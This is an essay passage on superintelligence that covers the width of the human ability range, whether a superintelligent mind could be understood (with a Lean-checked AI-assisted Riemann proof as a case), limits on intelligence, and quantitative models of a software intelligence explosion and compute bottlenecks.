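Yudkowsky may be right that the village idiot is much further from a chimpanzee than from Einstein, but he can't establish this by listing the brain parts that all humans share. Chimpanzees have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, and primates have almost all the structures and cell types found in a mouse's brain. Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests that a small difference in design can produce a large difference in ability, and perhaps the same is true between one person and another.

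AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in several games, which is some evidence that the range is not narrow. If it were, and machines improved at a fairly steady pace, they should have crossed it quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at the level of a human beginner, about 800 Elo, in 1957. The first program rated higher than any human, at 2902, appeared 49 years later, in 2006. English draughts took about 38 years, according to the same project's *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go took more than 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

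The chess figures fit Yudkowsky's diagram especially poorly. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year over the next fourteen years, by the end of which the best program had reached 3558. Progress was therefore fairly steady, and most of it took place inside the human range. The diagram implies a long stretch below the human beginner, but programs seem to have spent almost no time there, since a program that played at beginner level was probably the first complete one.

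There are good replies to this evidence. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly through talent combined with many years of practice, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing brains. AI has also crossed the human range quickly on some tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that in ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what is in a photograph, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one between 2012 and 2015. The number of years also depends on how hard people are working on the problem and how fast their computers are. Genewein and colleagues cite an international review that found AI systems mastering many tests at an accelerating pace in recent years. So the old game results show that the human range can be wide, at least when measured by performance at one task, but not that machines will take decades to cross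 it in general reasoning.

The room for improvement on human performance also varies by task, so a superintelligence could be far above us in some fields and barely above us in others. Computers reached perfect play in draughts thirteen years after they passed the best human players, and the only way to improve on perfect play is to exploit the mistakes of weaker opponents. Nobody knows of such a limit for chess. Ord notes that even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games that start from an unfair position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

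### Putting numbers on the gap

Yudkowsky's diagram needs a scale, as does any claim that one gap is as large as another. Chess has an unusually good one, the Elo system. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An 800-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. The table shows how the expected score changes as the lead grows.

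| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten but adds less to the expected score than the last 400 did.

The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison between two gaps. The highest human chess rating is 2882. The best program of 2020 was rated 676 points above that, and a beginner is rated 2,082 points below it. (Humans and programs are rated on different lists, so the comparison is rough.) In Elo points, the program was about a third as far above the best human as the best human was above the beginner. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. If the beginner's strength is 1, the best human's is about 160,000 and the program's is nearly 8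 million. On that scale, the program was about 48 times as far above the best human as the best human was above the beginner. Someone could use the chess results to support either Hofstadter's picture or Yudkowsky's by choosing the units.

General intelligence is harder to measure than skill at chess. Ord separates two problems. First, people disagree about what to measure. AI researchers usually test many different capabilities, but the computer scientist François Chollet holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new ones. A model that can do a great deal after reading most of the internet might do well by the first standard and badly by the second. Even people who agree to measure capabilities must decide how to weight them. Second, even an agreed ranking of every system from least to most intelligent would not determine what number to give each one. As in chess,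 the same progress could speed up on one reasonable scale and slow down on another.

The Legg–Hutter score is one proposal for a universal measure. It gives a single number by averaging a system's performance across every task that a computer could in principle represent, with more weight on simpler tasks. These include countless tasks that nobody cares about, and no computer could run the system that would achieve the highest score. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a guide to their own definitions but do not apply it literally.

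Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two gaps depends on the units chosen to measure intelligence, so it is safer to read the animal analogy as a claim about tasks. The machines would be able to do a great many things that we could neither do nor learn to do, just as a chimpanzee cannot learn algebra.

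Measures that seem free of these problems can still mislead. The evaluation organisation METR reports a *time horizon* for AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. Hours are a real unit, and the horizon has been growing at least exponentially. Ord points out that it behaves rather like the average time between failures. If a system went from one mistake in every hundred hours of work to one in every thousand, and then to none, the time between its failures would go from 100 hours to 1,000 to infinity, while the share of hours without a mistake would go from 99 per cent to 99.9 to 100. An infinite value on the first measure therefore doesn't mean that anything about the system has become infinite.

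An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of any length with perfect reliability, provided they were the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. Ord argues that such a system might still be less intelligent than a person, because the benchmark does not test abilities such as creativity or learning continually from a few examples. Other AI systems could also be far better at computer work, if they could solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

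## Whether such a mind would be beyond our understanding

The animal analogy suggests that we would be unable to understand superintelligent machines, as well as being less capable than them. Hofstadter said in a 2023 interview that AI would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, and this is part of what distresses him. Vinge made a similar comparison in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. He thought the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, he joked, a goldfish and a human. Human minds had been flexible enough to absorb earlier technologies, but Vinge expected this change to be too large for them, except perhaps for people who enhanced their own minds.

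### What insects get right about people

The cryptographer Hal Finney had already questioned the insect version of the analogy on the same list. Insects probably don't understand anything in our sense of the word, so it is no surprise that they don't understand us. Finney thought a fairer comparison would use whatever insects have in place of understanding. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so it must have some model of the world, even if it is no more conscious than a robot. This model also works on humans, in as much detail as the butterfly needs, because butterflies avoid large animals and some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Finney argued that we might likewise predict some simple things about superintelligent machines without coming close to following their thoughts. He thought one way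 might be to reason from selection and evolution, as the economist Robin Hanson had done.

Finney is right that prediction does not require much understanding. Someone who can't guess a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win. But he judged insects only by what their models represent, and those models may leave out what matters most to them. For example, a butterfly that flees from every walker cannot foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow.

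Others on the list, in posts that Hanson later collected with Finney's, doubted that incomprehensibility would be new. Damien Sullivan argued that companies already produce things no single mind can grasp. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, but people build them by dividing the work. Michael Lorrey compared the singularity to a horizon, which recedes as you approach it, because people whose intelligence is growing can also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word from the point of view of a person who became greater than human. A receding horizon is little help to anyone whose intelligence isn't growing, and Lorrey himself expected some groups of people to become incomprehensible to one another.

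### Ideas we might be unable to form

A dog cannot learn what a prime number is, and it does not know that it is missing anything. The philosopher Colin McGinn generalised this point in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans things that a monkey cannot. McGinn argued that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He thought the explanation was natural, and that a differently built mind might be able to grasp it.

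If McGinn is right that minds have such limits, Vinge's goldfish is a fair comparison. Human brains evolved to deal with the problems of one kind of primate, and it would be rather surprising if they could also grasp everything else. However, it is hard to find an agreed example of an idea that humans cannot grasp. McGinn chose consciousness, arguing that we observe the mind only through introspection and the brain only through perception. He doubted that concepts from either source could connect the two. Many philosophers reject this argument. The long failure to solve the problem is also weak evidence that it is beyond us, since mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years even though a proof existed all along.

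AI might even make the human mind less mysterious. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) discusses Chandra Sripada's argument that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles of intelligent thought, so studying the models could explain human abilities that once seemed mysterious. But this might not explain McGinn's own example, because we could learn exactly how a brain solves a problem and still not know why solving it feels like anything.

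### Whether people are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that anything is closed to us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can create any explanation that any mind can create. One way to reach that conclusion starts from the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any mind, as accurately as we like.
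2. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do whatever a universal computer can, by following a program one step at a time.
3. So a person can carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking.
4. So a person can understand whatever a superintelligence understands, given enough time and memory.

If this is right, machines could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could use technology to increase our own. Deutsch thinks that believing in a deeper barrier amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

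The first three steps are fairly safe for anyone who accepts that thinking is a physical process, but the fourth does not follow from them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could likewise produce correct output without knowing why it was correct. Searle's critics reply that the man, the rulebook and the paper together might understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man still doesn't, and the question here is what people would understand. A home computer from the 1980s is also a universal computer, given enough storage, but that doesn't enable it to explain anything.

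Besides his argument from hardware, Deutsch holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that a mind that can do this in one field can do it in all of them. His evidence is the success of science, through which a primate that evolved on the savannah has worked out what stars are made of. But a mind unable to grasp some ideas could have the same success with the ideas it could grasp.

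Limits on time and memory further weaken the fourth step. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, a person carrying out one instruction a second with a pencil would need more than 300,000 years to reproduce one second of thought. A computer could do it faster, but then the person would only be looking at the result, not following the steps.

Paper can store a long argument, but a reader has to hold much of it in mind at once to see how it fits together. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, suggests that we feel we understand something when we have a theory of it small enough to run in our heads. Some things may have no such theory. Logicians have known since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. So even if Deutsch is right that the machines would differ from us only in speed and memory, they could still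 be beyond our understanding in practice. Someone who lives eighty years could not learn an idea that takes a thousand years to learn. People could overcome this limit by adding hardware to their brains, but that would make them more like the machines.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess can be used to test how much people can learn from a system far better than they are. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer write that within nine hours it was playing at a level no human will ever match. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find out whether AlphaZero had learned anything new that people could be taught.

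Researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. The network represents each position it evaluates as a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered and rejected, and searched for a direction that reliably separated the two. They kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another neural network played better on relevant positions after training on examples of it, and new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

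Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from the moves. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

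The result counts against the idea that a superior mind's knowledge must be beyond our understanding. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's study learned little from demonstrations, whereas the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero without any explanation. But four players and a small set of puzzles are not much evidence, and some of the gain could be chance or practice. The teachability filter also removed concepts that the second network could not learn, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn. The grandmasters learned a few of its ideas but remained far weaker than it.

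### Checking a proof and understanding it

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the interesting places where the function equals zero lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The proof probably contains more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

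Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four tests. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib, which rules out a proof of some easier statement with the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Together, the tests established that the proof is correct without anyone having to understand it.

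Reading the proof's 17 million lines would take about sixteen years at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which would take less than a month at the same speed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the shorter version proves the same theorems and passes the same kinds of check, so most of the original's length was unnecessary. But a shorter proof is not always easier to follow. Sernau's group also produced a readable edition, which is longer, at 300,000 lines.

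Mathematicians so far understand the proof's outline and ingredients. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a very early analysis the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from three estimates, one of them an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses and works through the simplest case in full, but proves none of the thirteen outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the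 proof. Three days later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, predicted an "arduous" journey to "rigorous human understanding".

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the theorem is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede don't think a logical proof alone solves a problem. They were writing in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the distinction fits the Riemann proof even better. A few days earlier, Tao (2026) had worried that a mostly AI-generated answer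 could spoil a problem as a source of further advances.

None of this shows that the proof contains an idea humans cannot form. Zador used a program to sort its steps into fields of mathematics and found that they spread across the equivalent of twelve fields, with 29 per cent of the links between steps joining two different fields. Both figures were higher than for the four other proofs he examined, three of which humans had found. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and relied on a program for the sorting. Still, they suggest that the proof is hard to follow because of its size and breadth, which is what Deutsch would predict. Work done with AI can also be readable. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and two colleagues also published a human-readable proof, made with heavy AI assistance, about the equations for frictionless fluids.

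The same systems that produce these proofs can help explain them, as Rubinstein's guide shows. But a readable explanation may not match what the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. People who relied on explanations from a much more capable mind would have the same problem on a larger scale. They could check the formal result, but not always whether the explanation gave the real reason for it.

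Speed is a further difficulty, even if we can understand each result. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres also cites, expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results at once, most from a single prompt each. If machines make discoveries faster than people can absorb them, the backlog will keep growing. Kempes and Krakauer compare superintelligence to a visiting alien civilisation and point out that learning what it knows might take generations, which they think would give scientists plenty of interesting work.

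### How high the scale goes

How far behind we could fall also depends on how intelligent anything can be. Ord points out that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting mind as if it knew everything. He lists several lower ceilings where it might stop, which could leave machines at quite different levels of intelligence.

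Chaotic systems such as the weather are the clearest case of a limit that even a perfect reasoner would face, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, making the initial measurements a million times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty doublings, or forty days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster, so the gain would be smaller. A more intelligent reasoner could improve the measurements and the model, but could not change how fast the errors grow. Ord adds that other agents may be just as hard to predict.

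Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce a new drug's ten-year side effects from facts that nobody has collected. It could learn more from each experiment than we do, run many at once and replace some with simulations, but it would still have to wait for some processes to finish. Mathematics has no such delay, which is one reason to expect results we can't understand there before they appear in medicine.

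Resources also limit how intelligent a mind could become. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a mind confined to the solar system would have only one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars to run on. Expanding further would be slow, so if a mind the size of a galaxy could be more intelligent, nobody would meet one for a very long time. The solar system's limit is itself a long way off, since the Sun gives out roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

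The remaining limits are lower, and a self-improving system might reach them much sooner. Silicon chips may stop improving far short of what physics allows. Neural networks may use computing power much less effectively than some undiscovered method. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down, such as how a material feels when it is about to break, so a system could be brilliant in general and still unable to learn certain skills. Progress could also stall before any of these limits because of a flaw in the AI that started it.

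Nobody knows where these lower ceilings are. A system might get past one, for example by inventing a better kind of chip, but Ord argues that an explosion could also end there. We might then live beside machines whose proofs we could not follow but whose weather forecasts were only a little better than ours.

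## The feedback loop, step by step

How quickly machines could reach any of these ceilings depends on how much each AI speeds up work on the next one. Researchers have modelled this loop with a few simple equations. Most of these models hold the stock of computer chips fixed, because new chip factories take years to build. If better algorithms alone could keep progress speeding up, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether that could happen depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

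### One trip round the loop

Suppose an AI agent at a company has an idea for training models with less computing power. It writes the code and tries the idea on a small model, because a full training run would use too much of the company's computing power. Most ideas fail at this point. If this one works, the agent tries it on a larger model, since a change that helps a small model does not always help a big one. The company then combines it with other successful changes and trains its next model. The loop is complete when that model starts doing research, and the time it takes to go round once is the *generation time*.

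Small versions of this already happen. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. It would take 69 such cuts to halve the time. Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

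A successful change can help the next round of research by making the AI more efficient, so that the same chips run more copies of it, or more capable, so that it can do work that only people could do before. The simplest models count only efficiency. They assume that AI can already do research as well as a person, and calculate what happens as the number of these artificial researchers grows. Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on improving their own intelligence.

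### An equation for research

Most of these models start from an equation in the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, here meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. The other two numbers describe the ways research gets less productive.

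λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 per cent faster, because they repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were 0, a fixed number of researchers could improve technology by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, the percentage falls by 29 per cent each time technology doubles. For any β above 0, a fixed research staff makes slower and slower percentage progress.

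Jones was writing about human researchers, whereas better AI adds to the supply of researchers. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power *C* for running AI researchers, their number is *C* × *A*. Putting that in place of *L* gives

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

or, more simply, *k* × *A*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and the *growth exponent* *p* is 1 + λ − β.

Suppose *A* doubles. There are now twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. But ideas have become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, the percentage growth rate falls.

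Economists usually state the condition in terms of the *returns to research*, *r*, which equals λ divided by β. It is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough labour for the next one. Economists can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β because, over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

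*r* and *p* cross 1 at the same point, but they are different numbers, related by *p* = 1 + β(*r* − 1). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.2, then *r* is 2.5 and *p* is 1.3. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, *p* is still 1.3 but *r* is only 1.5. They are easy to confuse, especially because some papers, including Ord's, use *r* for the growth exponent.

### Ten doublings

In this model, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.5. Ten doublings make *A* about a thousand times larger.

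| β | Growth exponent *p* | Returns *r* | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 39 months | 182 months |

All three start at the same speed, so nobody could distinguish them by the first doubling alone. By the tenth, the fastest is doubling every four weeks and the slowest about every three years. The slowest still improves a thousandfold, but it takes fifteen years.

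When *p* is 1.3, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 and so on. If this pattern held, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 32 months. This is singular growth, and something would have to interrupt it. For example, suppose each trip round the loop doubles *A* but takes at least three months, because training and testing a new model takes that long. The first four doublings are unaffected and take 18 months. The next six take three months each, so the first ten take about 36 months instead of 28. After that, *A* keeps doubling every three months, so it grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

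### Why the length of a trip matters

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next one. But a model cannot help with research until its training is finished. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate steps, each with its own generation time and gain.

He proves that growth is singular only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. If every generation takes six months, only twenty fit into ten years, and twenty finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

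The size of the gains therefore matters much less than one might expect. Suppose the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, so that *A* soon becomes too large to write down. Growth is still not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so infinitely many trips would take for ever. Suppose instead that the *n*th trip takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01 years, and only adds 1/*n* to *A*. This growth is singular, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

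Chalmers's four-year example meets both conditions, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the same example in 1985. Moravec later showed that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the trips still take a finite time in total, but if it is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. In both versions, chipmakers would have to release new generations of chips at ever shorter intervals, eventually within seconds of each other.

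Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. But it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

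If trips around the loop stop getting shorter, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at its usual pace. As AI takes over more of the work, trips get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once trips can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each trip still yields roughly the same percentage gain. Finally, growth tapers off as the system approaches some ceiling.

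This makes singular growth less likely, but it is not very reassuring. Suppose each trip doubles *A*, and the trips take 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, with the *n*th taking 6/*n* months. This growth is not singular, but its first ten doublings take less than 18 months, compared with 28 in the singular case in the table, and it stays ahead for more than a hundred doublings. By then *A* would be more than 10³⁰ times its starting value, and some physical limit would probably have stopped both processes long before. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

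It would also be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. If AI's monthly rate of improvement kept rising by ten percentage points, from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and so on, *A* would never become infinite, even though the first few months might look like the start of singular growth. Ord argues that returns above 1 over a limited period are only weak evidence of an explosion, because they could fall later, just as returns below 1 could rise.

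### Estimates of the returns

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) estimates *r* by comparing how fast software has improved in several fields with how fast research effort has grown. Its estimates range from about 1 to 4, which would mean that progress speeds up once AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this range with other published estimates. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 or 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, but nearly all have ranges that extend below it.

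Even if *r* is above 1, progress might speed up only briefly or slightly. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ran simulations with different values for the returns, the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Like Eth and Davidson, they start from when AI has fully automated AI research.

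Tadepalli models partial automation, dividing research into tasks AI can do and tasks that still need people. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets millions of AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread a fixed supply of AI labour across them. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and progress eventually slows.

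Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. He pools four estimates and concludes that the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold each year. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would therefore make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going.

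Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates, from the lengths of METR's own test tasks, that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. It also assumes that the lengths of 96 test tasks are representative of task lengths in AI research, where some projects last months.

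Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent, only capability improved fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on rather poor historical data.

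Efficiency is usually the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Finding out how fast it is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of that rate, which range from 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

Returns just above 1 also speed up growth less than the word "explosion" suggests. In the simple model, if λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 54 months with returns of 1.07, compared with 60 months under ordinary exponential growth. They take about 28 months at the top of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency and nearly 65 years at the bottom. The evidence he uses is therefore compatible with both an explosion that is over within a few years and progress that becomes extremely slow.

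Tadepalli's model may also leave out something that could speed up an explosion. If AI became better than the best people at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain on one task. It also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow or prevent an explosion.

### Whether computing power would hold it back

A million AI researchers may not make much progress if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. This is the *compute bottleneck*, probably the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion. Its strength depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

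Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of one input to another when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output, however much of the other there is.

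Whitfill and Wu worked out how σ affects the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, λ must still be greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, because labour is only one of two inputs. If σ is below 1, an endless explosion is possible only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They find this fairly implausible, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

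They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, the companies choose between staff and raw computing power. As chips became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more computing power per employee. The estimate is 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

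Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they had no good alternative to large experiments. The resulting estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

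So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to guess many of the wages. They also assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs that year. The two sources may define research differently, and a wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But if it changed a lot over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

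Those who doubt the bottleneck argue that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and learn more from small models. If the results of an experiment one-thousandth the size of a full training run carry over to the largest models, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute for one full run. But a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Those who expect a bottleneck reply that some ideas work, or fail, only at full size.

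A bottleneck can still allow a large burst of progress before it takes effect. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if labour and computing power count equally at the start, unlimited labour can increase research effort at most twofold when σ is 0.5, sixteenfold when it is 0.8, and 512-fold when it is 0.9. All three values are below 1, so none allows an endless explosion, but a sixteenfold increase could still bring many years of progress in a short time. If σ is close to zero, as in the near-frontier estimate, there would be hardly any burst.

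In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case where σ is 1, and give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour the remaining third. That cuts the effective returns to about a third, so an estimate of *r* that ignores the bottleneck would have to be above 3 for progress to speed up. Of the estimates Tadepalli compares, only the upper parts of a few ranges are that high. Ho and Whitfill argue that companies could settle the question by experiment, for example by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing their progress.

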